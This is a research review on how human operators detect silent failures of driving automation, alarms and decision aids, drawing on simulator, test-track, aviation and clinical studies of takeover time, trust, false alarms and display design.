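In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested how drivers respond to automation failures while doing a non-driving-related task (NDRT). Thirty drivers sat in a moving simulator with their hands off the wheel, travelling at 70 mph on a simulated motorway. Each experienced 12 failures, six in each of two drives. At each failure, the automation switched off, the steering shifted by 0.2 degrees, which is hard to notice, and a dashboard symbol changed without a sound.

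In one drive, participants watched the road and read out words from roadside signs. In the other, they also searched a touchscreen for arrows that pointed upwards.

| | Road and signs only | Touchscreen task as well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fixations on the road in the 10 seconds before a failure | 75% | 34% |
| Average takeover time | 1.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Times the car left its lane | 15 | 35 |

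(The paper prints the two takeover times the other way round, but it says that the touchscreen task made drivers slower.)

The drivers recovered from all 360 failures, but they had read beforehand that the automation would fail. They also learned to expect failures, and their average takeover time fell from 2.21 seconds for the first failure in a set of three to 1.57 seconds for the third. Drivers responded faster on curves (1.52 seconds) than on straight roads (2.41 seconds), yet 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on curves. A car that stops steering leaves its lane sooner on a curve, so even a quick response can be too late to prevent a departure.

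Alambeigi and McDonald (2021) compared failures with and without an alert at two levels of urgency. The missing alert made little practical difference to the average takeover time, but drivers without one braked or swerved harder and came closer to a collision. Measuring takeover time alone would therefore have missed most of the danger. The size of the alert's effect on drivers' responses depended on the urgency of the situation, which mattered more overall than the alert did. One possible reason for the harsher responses is that an alert gives drivers a moment to prepare, whereas without one they begin to act while still working out what is wrong.

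### Failures a driver can foresee

Operators can anticipate some failures that come without an alert. For example, a driver who knows that the car tends to follow the line at the edge of the road can anticipate a failure on seeing a turning lane ahead. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) compared such failures with ones that nothing on the road foreshadowed. A later paper from the same University of Toronto group, *Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation* (DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez, 2020), calls the predictable kind system-limit failures and the unpredictable kind system-malfunction failures.

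Hopkins recruited 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used automated steering or adaptive cruise control. She taught them the system's limits, quizzed them, and gave them a practice drive with one predictable failure and one unpredictable failure. In the predictable failure, the car reached a junction and followed the edge line into a right-turn lane instead of going straight. In the unpredictable one, it veered right on a straight road. Participants could earn money by playing a word-matching game on a tablet during the drives.

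Without a display, drivers put their hands on the wheel an average of 1.85 seconds sooner at the junction than at the unpredictable failure. Hopkins had divided the drivers into two groups, which used different displays in their other drives. Without a display, 21% of one group and 47% of the other had their hands on the wheel before the car went wrong at the junction, compared with 6% and 0% before the unpredictable failure.

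Only 5% of one group and 18% of the other took over before the failure at the junction. The rest waited to see whether the car would fail, although everyone had learned what it might do there.

### Crashes with hands on the wheel

Test-track experiments in Sweden are less reassuring than the simulator results, which could suggest that a driver who watches the road will cope. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes two of these experiments, both using real cars in which a hidden person simulated part of the automation.

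In the first, drivers supervised an assisted driving system while following another car. The car in front suddenly moved aside to avoid an obstacle, such as a rubbish bag, and the driver behind had to avoid the obstacle too. The system gave no alert. A third of the drivers responded late or not at all, and crashed. Drivers instructed to keep their hands on the wheel crashed as often as those who were not, and responded in much the same way.

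In the second experiment, the automation needed no supervision, and it alerted the driver to take over shortly before the obstacle came into view. Every driver took over and none crashed, whether the automated drive was short or long, and all drives were under 15 minutes. Comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the alert, because the systems were different and drivers in the second experiment were already back in control when they first saw the obstacle.

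Drivers looking elsewhere is not enough to explain the crashes in the first experiment. Louw and colleagues report that in a related 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, over a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a rubbish bag while looking at it, even though they had received explicit and detailed instructions.

These drivers saw the obstacle, but to avoid it they also had to conclude that the car would not deal with it. A car that has handled everything so far gives its driver good reason to think that it will handle this too, so a driver can watch the road without expecting to act. Pipkorn suggests that some drivers may not understand that they need to respond.

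A short wait can cause a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h when the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle 75 metres away. A driver who brakes hard (8 m/s²) after 0.8 seconds stops with 16 metres to spare. A driver who first waits one second to see whether the car will brake by itself, and then takes the same 0.8 seconds to start braking, hits the obstacle at 43 km/h.

The view through the windscreen gives little help in that first second. Safe-D (2021), an American road-safety research centre, found that models based on looming, the growth of an object's image as it comes closer, matched drivers' responses to silent failures better than models with a standard reaction time. For an object of width *W* at distance *D*, approached at speed *v*, the image grows at about

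*Wv* / *D*²

radians per second. A bag 60 cm wide, approached at 90 km/h, grows by only 0.15 degrees per second at 75 metres. At 25 metres it grows by 1.4 degrees per second, nine times as fast, but then only one second remains. Anyone who waits until the danger looks obvious has waited too long.

A driver may therefore need a rule that doesn't depend on judging whether the car will brake, such as braking if it hasn't begun to slow by the point where the driver would normally brake. None of these experiments tested such a rule. It would cause some needless braking, which could be dangerous with a vehicle close behind.

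### What each remedy has to detect

Designers have proposed several ways to help operators with silent failures. A remedy that works only when the system detects a problem improves handover requests but can't help with unknown unknowns. The table sorts the proposals by whether they depend on the system detecting the problem.

| Remedy | Must the system detect that something is wrong? | What the operator still has to do |
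|---|---|---|
| Display of the objects detected | No | Notice that a real object has no mark |
| Display of the planned path | No | Notice that the path leads into a hazard |
| Display of the system's reliability | Yes | Prepare when the reading falls |
| Attention monitoring | No, but it must detect an inattentive operator | Recognise the failure and act |
| Training on particular failures | No, but the trainers must know about them | Recognise the circumstances |
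| Shared control | No | Keep steering, and resist a wrong push |

### Showing what the car sees and plans

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested the first two remedies with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who owned cars with driving automation or were familiar with it. In a moving simulator, the drivers followed a city route with six silent failures. Three involved hazards visible from the start, such as roadworks, and three involved hazards hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

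Each driver had one of four arrangements, projected onto the view ahead:

- no display
- a perception display, which drew a coloured box and a label around each detected object
- a plan display, which drew the car's intended path for the next 3–5 seconds as a green line, with a shaded area for its stopping distance
- both displays together.

When the system failed, no alarm sounded. The box that should have surrounded the hazard was missing, or the green line ran straight into the hazard, or both. A driver with the perception display might see a man crossing the road and notice that he was the only pedestrian without a blue box.

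The perception display improved awareness and the plan display improved trust. On a seven-point questionnaire, drivers with the perception display rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display and 0.45 points higher than drivers with both displays, so the green line may have cluttered the view. Trust scores, which ranged from 0 to 91, were 15.5 points higher with the plan display and 20.8 points higher with both. The perception display alone did not raise trust significantly.

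The extra trust was probably not a benefit. These drivers repeatedly faced a silent failure, and a display that increases trust in such a car could lead them to wait when they should brake.

It is less clear whether either display prevented crashes. Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 cases analysed (85%), and display type had no significant direct effect on this. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect. In this part of the analysis, all three displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness was associated with more successful takeovers. The perception display showed the strongest link and was the only one with a significant indirect effect on how early drivers took over.

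This may not be cause and effect, because drivers filled in the awareness questionnaire after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time. Someone who has just failed to react may well conclude they hadn't been very aware, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers. The study was also small, with 12 drivers for each display. The researchers estimate that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so not finding a direct effect isn't good evidence that the displays are useless.

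The surroundings made a much clearer difference. Drivers took over 0.59 seconds later at night, and 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start. These are large effects, since the average driver took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. (The paper's discussion describes awareness as higher at night, but its results put it 0.25 points lower.)

The perception display doesn't help the operator notice that the system has missed a hidden hazard, because the operator has to see the object to notice that its box is missing. While the pedestrian is behind the parked car, the operator sees neither a box nor a pedestrian, so nothing looks wrong.

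A driver can compare the boxes drawn around detected objects with the real street, but a remote operator cannot see the street directly. If the operator of a delivery robot sees only a diagram of the objects the robot has detected, a glass door that the sensors miss will not appear in it. The operator needs the camera picture itself, with the detections drawn on top.

The same idea can help the user of a software agent when one of the agent's twelve monthly sales files is labelled "March" but contains the figures for May. A table listing each file with the first and last dates in its data would show May twice, which the user could spot in seconds.

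### Reliability displays

A reliability display continuously shows the operator the system's estimate of how well it will cope. Hopkins gave 17 of her drivers a display of seven blue bars on the windscreen. The bars disappeared one by one over the last half minute before a failure. Six seconds before the failure, the display turned orange and a beep sounded. The other 19 drivers received an ordinary takeover request, also with a beep, six seconds before the failure.

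| Drivers who took over before the car went wrong | No display | Takeover request | Reliability display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable failure | 5% and 18% | 37% | 94% |
| Unpredictable failure | 0% | 41% | 82% |

The comparison favoured the reliability display, whose results look like the best of any remedy. The display gave drivers much more notice than the takeover request, and every fall in its reading came before a failure, so drivers never learned to doubt it. Hopkins points this out and recommends that later experiments let the reading rise and fall without a failure.

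More importantly, neither display dealt with a silent failure. The experimenter knew when the car would go wrong and programmed the display accordingly. The driver could not predict the veer on the straight road, but the simulated system gave 26 seconds' notice of it. A real car can give such notice of a junction on its map or fog that its sensors can measure, but if its software failed to detect a truck, all seven bars would stay lit until the crash.

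A display of the system's doubt fails when the signal behind it is wrong. If a classifier labels the white dog as a cat with 99.9% confidence, a reliability display would show 99.9%, and the operator would have even less reason to look at the picture. The perception display has an advantage here because it leaves the interpretation of a missing box to someone with another view of the scene.

Reliability displays are still useful for known unknowns. A gradual fall in displayed reliability gives a driver time to finish a sentence, put down the tablet and look around, which a sudden request to take over would not. But designers can't rely on these displays to protect against failures the system doesn't detect.

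### Monitoring the operator's attention

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a programme on a phone. A camera aimed at the driver's face could have detected this without relying on the software that misjudged the pedestrian. Attention monitoring therefore remains useful when the driving system is confidently wrong.

Louw and colleagues suggest that their eye-tracking results could support such monitors, though they did not test one. The car left its lane after about 20% of failures when drivers had the touchscreen task and about 8% when they did not. As a rough estimate, a monitor that kept every driver off the touchscreen might therefore prevent more than half of the departures among drivers who, like those in the study, knew failures were coming.

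Driver monitoring cannot address the remaining 8% or the crashes on the test tracks. A camera can detect where the driver is looking, and a sensor in the wheel can detect whether the driver's hands are on it, but neither can detect whether the driver expects to brake. The drivers who crashed in the study by Victor and colleagues would have passed a gaze check right up to the collision.

If a driver fails the check by ignoring repeated warnings, some cars switch the automation off, which hands the steering to someone who has just shown they were not paying attention. It would be safer for the car to slow down and stop, as in the fallback for an unanswered request.

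### Training on particular failures

Training can prepare operators for a failure that the system never detects, but only if someone has already found it. The list of limits drawn up before release is the natural basis for this training. For example, a delivery firm that knows its robots ignore loads hanging from cranes can show its operators a dozen pictures of cranes.

Explanations alone seem to do little to prepare operators. The drivers in the study by Victor and colleagues had detailed instructions, and over a quarter still crashed. Hopkins trained all her participants, so her experiment can't measure what the training added. Even with training, many drivers moved their hands to the wheel at the junction, but most of them still let the car make its mistake before they took over.

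Experience of a failure appears to help more. In a simulator study by Louw and colleagues, takeover times fell by more than half a second within three failures. Nobody has shown how long such an improvement lasts. Mole and colleagues point out that real failures should be rare, which leaves drivers few chances to practise. A driver who did well in training might therefore respond like a beginner months later.

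It would make sense to train operators to decide when to take over, as well as to recognise where the automation may fail. A trainee who has learned that the car may follow a turning lane should also have practised taking over before the lane begins, without waiting to see whether the car follows it. This training would still cover only the failures on the list. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had practised losing their airspeed readings, but not flying by hand at the altitude where they lost them.

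### Steering together

In all the remedies so far, the machine drives and the person watches. In shared control, both steer at once, so no handover is needed. A motor in the steering wheel pushes gently towards the automation's planned path, and the driver can follow the push or override it without switching anything off.

In a 2008 simulator study, Flemisch and colleagues made a sensor fail just before a curve. Every driver who had left the steering to the automation went off the road, while drivers who had been sharing the steering with it stayed in their lane. The system did not have to detect the failure, because these drivers were already holding the wheel and turning it when the automation's push on the wheel disappeared.

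However, the driver can also spoil a correct manoeuvre. In a 2020 simulator experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues had the automation swerve to avoid a pedestrian, either alone or by pushing on a wheel that the driver was holding. In some runs, they made it do nothing or steer into oncoming traffic. If the automation is right in 99% of emergencies and steers the wrong way in the other 1%, the experiment's collision rates imply the following totals for 1,000 emergencies.

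| Who steers | Collisions |
|---|---|
| The automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with a strong push | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with a weak push | 228 |

When the automation did nothing or steered the wrong way, the ranking reversed and shared control led to fewer collisions. The better arrangement therefore depends on how often the automation fails in the situations that matter. A designer with good evidence that the automation rarely fails in them should let it swerve alone, but by definition that evidence is missing for an unknown unknown.

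Drivers also went faster with shared control in a 2017 study by Melman and colleagues, averaging 113 km/h compared with 106 without it. The automation's push on the wheel is also a nuisance when the driver disagrees with it. On a test track in 2022, Petermeijer and colleagues had a car pass uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers who shared the steering had to hold the wheel against the push, but they still preferred this to having to take over.

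The drivers in the test-track crashes had their hands on the wheel, but it was turning by itself, so the crashes do not necessarily count against shared control. In shared control, a driver who stops steering soon drifts off course, at least if the system pushes only weakly on the wheel. A push strong enough to keep the car in its lane unaided would let the driver's mind wander again.

Shared control is most suitable where the limits of the automation are poorly understood and problems can develop within a second or two, as on a busy city street. On a motorway, where a car can warn its driver well in advance and stop safely by itself, shared control removes most of the comfort of automation for a small gain.

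### Cockpits and hospitals

Airline pilots can miss a silent failure even though airlines select and train them, they work in pairs, and at cruising height they usually have minutes to respond where a driver has seconds. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board found in its final report (2010) that a faulty altimeter had given a height of minus 8 feet while the plane was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle responded as if the plane were about to touch down and cut the engine power.

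None of the three pilots in the cockpit corrected the falling speed until a stall warning sounded, and by then the plane was too low to recover. They had joined the descent path from above, so low power was right at first and the failure looked like normal operation.

Two of the remedies above were present in some form. The pilots' displays showed the speed and the throttle's mode, "RETARD", which indicated what the automation was doing. The airline also had the kind of rule that might help drivers, requiring crews to abandon any approach that was not stable at 1,000 feet, but this crew continued. One accident can't establish how often pilots miss such failures, but it shows that training, extra observers, a display and a rule can all fail at the same time.

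In medicine, a silent failure is a wrong answer that looks like any other. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians made fewer correct treatment decisions when the software showed them wrong ratings than when they worked without it. Inattention can't explain the drop, because the clinicians read every case carefully. Like the drivers who watched the obstacle, they had the evidence in front of them but gave too much weight to the software's ratings.

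Displays of what the software is responding to have helped less here than one might hope. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), an earlier experiment by the same group, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of a model. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the 73% they achieved alone. Heat maps of the X-ray areas behind the model's answer recovered only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, even though some of them highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

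The heat map is harder to check than a box around a pedestrian. Anyone can see when the display has failed to draw a box around a man in the road. To reject a heat map, a clinician has to know which part of the lung should matter for this patient, and a clinician who is certain of that hardly needs the software. Perception displays are therefore likely to work best where the operator can recognise the right answer at a glance and the machine sometimes misses it.

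For harder judgements, the order of work may matter more than the display. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists looked at the images before they turned on the software's marks. A radiologist who has already noted a suspicious area will notice if the software leaves it unmarked. The trial did not test this step separately, and reading first uses some of the time that the software was supposed to save.

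## How alerts change the operator's attention

Handover requests also affect how closely the operator watches the system afterwards, and so how ready the operator is for a failure that comes without a request. A remote operator who has answered forty needless questions from delivery robots may be slow to open the next one. If the robots have always asked in time, the operator may stop looking at their camera images between questions and miss a hazard the robots didn't recognize, such as a crane.

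### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished between two habits in papers of 2001 and 2004. *Compliance* is the operator's tendency to act when an alert sounds, and *reliance* is the tendency to take silence as a sign that all is well. False alarms should weaken compliance because they make alerts less believable, and misses should weaken reliance because they make silence less believable. An operator who relies less on silence checks the raw data more often when no alert has sounded, which leaves less attention for other work.

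Suppose a robot meets 1,000 cases. It asks the operator to decide in 50 of them, and 20 of those requests are justified. It stays silent in the other 950 and is wrong in 5 of them. So 40% of its requests are justified, and it is right in 99.5% of the cases where it stays silent. If the designer cuts the false alarms from 30 to 5, 80% of requests are justified, but the robot is still right in about 99.5% of the silent cases. On Meyer's account, the operator should then answer requests more readily but watch the robot as much as before.

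If false alarms also weaken reliance, removing them will lead the operator to watch less, which will make the five silent failures harder to catch.

### A test with 32 students

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two habits are separate. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the range changed every 30 seconds. One group had no help. The other three heard a synthetic voice announce gauge failures, with a different pattern of errors for each group. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials.

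| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure (with an aid, an announced one) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal running (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

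(The paper's text attaches 131 to the perfect aid and 98 to no aid, but it describes the aid as helping, which requires the reverse.)

Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students whose aid missed failures answered its announcements as fast as those with a perfect aid, but they tracked less well because they were watching the gauge. Watching it let them catch 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

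False alarms harmed both habits, responding to alarms and relying on silence. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with a perfect aid, and they were worse at finding failures than students with no aid. They also tracked badly while the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure. Their tracking was not significantly worse than that of students whose aid did miss failures, so the study doesn't establish which error harms tracking more.

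Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower confidence in the whole system because they are easy to notice. An operator who checks the gauge discovers a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss. They also consider a less damaging explanation, that students looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. They doubt this because looking early should have sped up the students' answers, which were slow.

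The early looks still matter. The aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so students had good reason to prepare for one. An operator whose system hands back only one case in a hundred has no such reason, and false alarms may do less to keep that operator watching.

### Ignoring, obeying or checking

Students in Dixon's experiment could always look at the gauge. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) examined what people do when checking an alarm is impossible, easy or slow. In its four experiments, 256 participants calculated orders of chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system screened containers of the plant's product for faults. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share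 of alarms that were genuine (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) by changing only the proportion of containers that were faulty.

In the first experiment, 56 people had to decide whether to act on alarms without checking if they were genuine. When 10% of alarms were genuine, people eventually acted on about 16% of all alarms, and when 70% or 90% were genuine, they acted on nearly all. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were genuine half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, three acted on nearly all, and the other 16 acted on some.

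The mixed strategy is a poor one if needless action and missed faults are equally bad. With 30% of alarms genuine, ignoring them all gives the right decision 70% of the time. Acting on a random 30% of them gives

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%

In the second experiment, 80 people could check a container, which took about eight seconds away from the ordering task. They now ignored very few alarms. Even when only 10% of alarms were genuine, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 70% were genuine, they were right only 82% of the time, partly because they obeyed more alarms without checking. Checking slowed the ordering task. In the three conditions with the least believable alarms, people completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

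Making the check last 14 seconds changed little in the third experiment. When the fourth experiment added another task, people returned to their old behaviour and ignored most of the alarms that were right only 10% of the time. An operator therefore needs both a quick way to check a request and enough time to use it.

When operators cannot check whether an alarm is genuine, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response if most alarms are genuine. If few are genuine but a missed event would be disastrous, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as is usual for collision-avoidance warnings in airliners.

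The experiments also measured how people responded when the system gave no alert. In the second experiment, participants almost never checked these silent cases when silence was right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of them when it was right 93% of the time. With the extra task, they checked only about 9% at the 93% level. So a few misses can sharply reduce people's reliance on silence, but a heavy workload restores much of it, whether or not the system is reliable enough to justify it.

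These participants knew how far to trust the system's silence because they had practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for every wrong decision, and the researchers had then given them the exact figures. An operator at work rarely gets such a signal after a silent failure, and a good system is right far more than 98% of the time when it stays silent. A busy operator would probably hardly ever check it unprompted.

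### Whether false alarms keep people watching

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms weakened reliance, which favours Meyer's original account over Dixon's result. But they acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to detect this effect, and the experiments could easily have hidden it. In the conditions with the most false alarms, the absence of an alarm was also the most reliable sign that nothing was wrong. That would have strengthened reliance and offset any weakening from the false alarms.

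The perceived stakes may matter too. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer asked 72 students to look for the digit 3 in a blurred picture that disappeared after one second. An aid indicated "target" or "no target", and the students could accept a small penalty to look again. When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, students with an aid prone to false alarms often re-checked after both indications. Students with the same kind of aid re-checked much less when the researchers described the task as sorting tissue.

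The cause is uncertain, because students with a balanced aid also re-checked "no target" verdicts more often than "target" verdicts, although both were right 80% of the time. A general reluctance to miss a target could explain part of the extra checking, even if false alarms did not reduce trust.

Among student pilots, more false alarms were associated with better flying. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had them keep a simulated aircraft steady while an alert helped them spot conflicts with other traffic. In one experiment, the simpler version of the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 cases. In another, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The pilots complied less with alerts at the second setting but flew better, as one would expect if fewer misses let them trust that no alert meant no conflict.

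The alerts in that second setting were right 72% of the time, compared with 56% in Dixon's group with false alarms. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore slow the operator's answers without affecting reliance, while a very large number harms both. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

Designers shouldn't add false alarms to keep operators alert, because false alarms reliably make operators less responsive to alerts and only sometimes make them watch the system more. But designers who remove false alarms should measure again how often operators look at the system when it is silent.

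### How reliable an aid has to be

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) summarises a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon of how accurate an alerting aid must be to help at all. The review combined 35 results from 20 studies and compared people using an aid with people doing the same task alone. The aid helped if it was right more than about 70% of the time. Below that, people did worse with it than without it.

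A bad aid can do harm even though people can ignore it. One reason is that people may keep depending on an aid below this level when they would do better to ignore it, as Wickens and Colcombe note. The review also found that busy operators accept some errors on the aided task to protect their other work.

In Schuler's analysis of 22 studies, when the share of alerts that were genuine rose by 10 percentage points, the share people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points. For silences, the share people accepted without checking rose by about 9 points when the share that were correct rose by 10. People obeyed more often than they checked once about 70% of alerts were genuine or about 60% of silences were correct, though the figures on checking come from only three articles for alerts and two for silences.

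The 70% figure is a poor target for a handover system. In the laboratory studies described here, the event to detect usually occurs in 30% to 50% of cases. If only one case in 500 is beyond a system's competence, a system that never asks for help is right 99.8% of the time but misses every case in which it should have asked. The designer needs to know how reliable the system is when it asks for help and, separately, how reliable it is when it stays silent.

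### Alerts that state their certainty

A *likelihood alarm* grades its alerts by how probable a real problem is. It might have a yellow light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault, whereas a binary alarm has only a red one. In a handover system, the grades could distinguish "please look when you can" from "take over now".

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarm systems with two, three and four grades, including the green light for "no fault". The 44 students worked in the simulated chemical plant and could not check the containers. Every system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, and the systems differed only in how they divided those alerts among the grades.

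| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share genuine | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three grades of alert than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from taking fewer needless actions. They did not ignore significantly fewer real faults, which is the more dangerous error.

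Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the fourth alert grade may have helped for another reason. The students acted on most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they may have been treating yellow as green. If so, a binary alarm with a higher threshold would have worked just as well.

The figures in the table support this explanation. Students had no other information, so their choices within each colour should have been no better than chance. With four grades, they would therefore take about 9 needless actions and ignore about 9 faults, making 18 errors. A binary alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would give 34 alerts, about 23 of them genuine. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people acted on nearly all alarms of about that quality. If the students did the same, they would take 11 needless actions and miss the 6 faults in the yellow group, making 17 errors.

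Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Sorkin and colleagues, who proposed likelihood alarms in 1988, tested six students and found a benefit only when the students' other task was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall advantage for three alarm levels over two. In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, the extra level sped up responses when the aircraft was easy to control and slowed them when it was hard to control, the opposite of what Sorkin's result would suggest.

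A graded alarm may do harm when the system is accurate. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had people search images of baggage for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. One version of the aid reported only "danger" or "safe", and the graded version added "warning" and "possible safe". People's performance with the two versions did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. At 90%, people did worse with the graded version than with the plain one, and worse than the aid would have done alone. With only six people at each accuracy level, the study is too small to justify rejecting graded alarms, but it is a reason to test them on accurate systems.

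Likelihood alarms are most useful when a binary alarm would be wrong so often that operators would ignore it, and when they have no quick way to check it. If the operator can open a camera picture in two seconds, the picture is more useful than a colour-coded alarm. Grading the alarm by likelihood does not help with confident errors, because these still show green.

### Bainbridge's ironies

All of these experiments gave people frequent errors to respond to. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described what happens when errors are rare. In the industrial plants and aircraft it discussed, designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, who was then supposed to watch the automation and take control when it failed.

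Bainbridge argued that having operators only monitor an automated process erodes the abilities they need to take it over. Manual skill declines without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing in the last few minutes, and they gain that knowledge by controlling it. And people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

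Bainbridge questioned whether alarms solve the problem of vigilance, since someone must still notice when the alarm system itself is not working. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She saw an irony in the fact that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical.

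The operator of a handover system still gets practice, but only on cases that are difficult for the system. A radiologist who reads only referred scans stays skilled at judging ambiguous ones but loses the habit of looking for an obvious tumour in a scan that the software has cleared.

### Does more automation always mean a worse failure?

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested part of Bainbridge's argument in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked each experiment's conditions by how much of the work the automation did, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while everything ran normally, but when the automation failed, they performed worse and knew less about the state of the system. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information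 to choosing what to do.

The more a system automates, the worse its operator may perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. If the effect is general, the operator of a system that chooses the action in most cases should be badly placed to take over when it chooses wrongly.

Jamieson and Skraaning disputed how general the lumberjack effect is. They reported that licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator did not show the expected trade-off, and argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect.

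Nuclear operators train for years, work in teams and have many independent instruments. Any of these could protect them from a loss that students suffer after an hour with a new display. But finding no effect in one demanding simulation is weak evidence that none exists, particularly for rare and unexpected failures. The owner of a partly automated car has much less training than a nuclear operator, so the meta-analysis is probably the safer guide to handovers on the road.

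### Watching the road after an alert

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a German test-track study that measured how an alert affected drivers' attention over the following minutes. DEKRA, a vehicle inspection company, ran the study with the Technical University of Dresden. The 49 participants had never used a highly automated car. They believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat controlled it with a hidden joystick. Participants read, wrote emails or did something else they chose.

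After several uneventful laps, some drivers received a takeover request for no apparent reason. The others received one with the message "sensor malfunction". A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without any alert.

Drivers had been watching the traffic and the car's controls 35% of the time. This rose to about 44% after the false alarm, measured over ten minutes, and to 54% after the silent error. Time spent watching the traffic increased about as much after the explained request as after the false alarm. So the rise to 44% seems to be a response to any request, and is poor evidence that false alarms have a special effect.

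The rise to 54% is harder to interpret. The silent error always came second, so its effect is mixed up with the effects of the earlier request and of spending longer in the car. DEKRA also reports that most drivers did not recognise the drift as dangerous, so alarm at the drift would be an odd explanation for their watching more.

Despite the extra watching, none of the drivers took control safely in time when the car drifted. Six took over late but just avoided leaving the lane completely, and 40 acted too late or not at all. After the earlier request, drivers had their hands on the wheel in 5.1 seconds on average, although four made no attempt to take over. A driver who looks up 44% of the time is still looking elsewhere most of the time, and a slow drift gives little reason to look up.

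### What silence teaches

The DEKRA drivers had less than an hour's experience with the car. An operator who uses a system for months receives many requests, and if the system issues them reliably, the operator may come to assume that the situation is safe whenever there is no request.

An operator who sees a robot report its problems can reasonably become more confident that it reports all of them. Suppose the operator first thinks it equally likely that the robot reports every problem or only nine in ten. The robot then reports 20 problems, and the operator notices no silent failures. If the robot reported only nine in ten, the chance of this happening would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The operator should now be 1 / (1 + 0.12) = 89% sure that the robot reports everything.

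The reasoning has two flaws. Some silent failures do no visible harm, as when a robot passes under a crane that drops nothing, so the record makes the robot look more reliable than it is. Also, if the 20 reports all concerned a muddy camera, they are evidence that the contrast check works, but not that the robot can recognise a crane.

It is still uncertain how strongly this affects real operators. People do check a silent system less as its silence becomes more trustworthy, but none of these experiments followed operators for months or varied the quality of requests while holding silent failures constant. DEKRA found that, in the short term, a justified request made drivers watch more. The first few requests may remind people that the system has limits, and after many more, people may come to trust it to detect those limits.

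A designer should plan for the possibility that operators who get used to good requests may look less often on their own. If the safety case assumes that an operator will catch half the silent failures, that figure has to be measured with operators who are already used to good requests. The better the requests become, the more the operator needs another reason to look, such as scheduled periods of manual control or required checks where the system is known to be weak.

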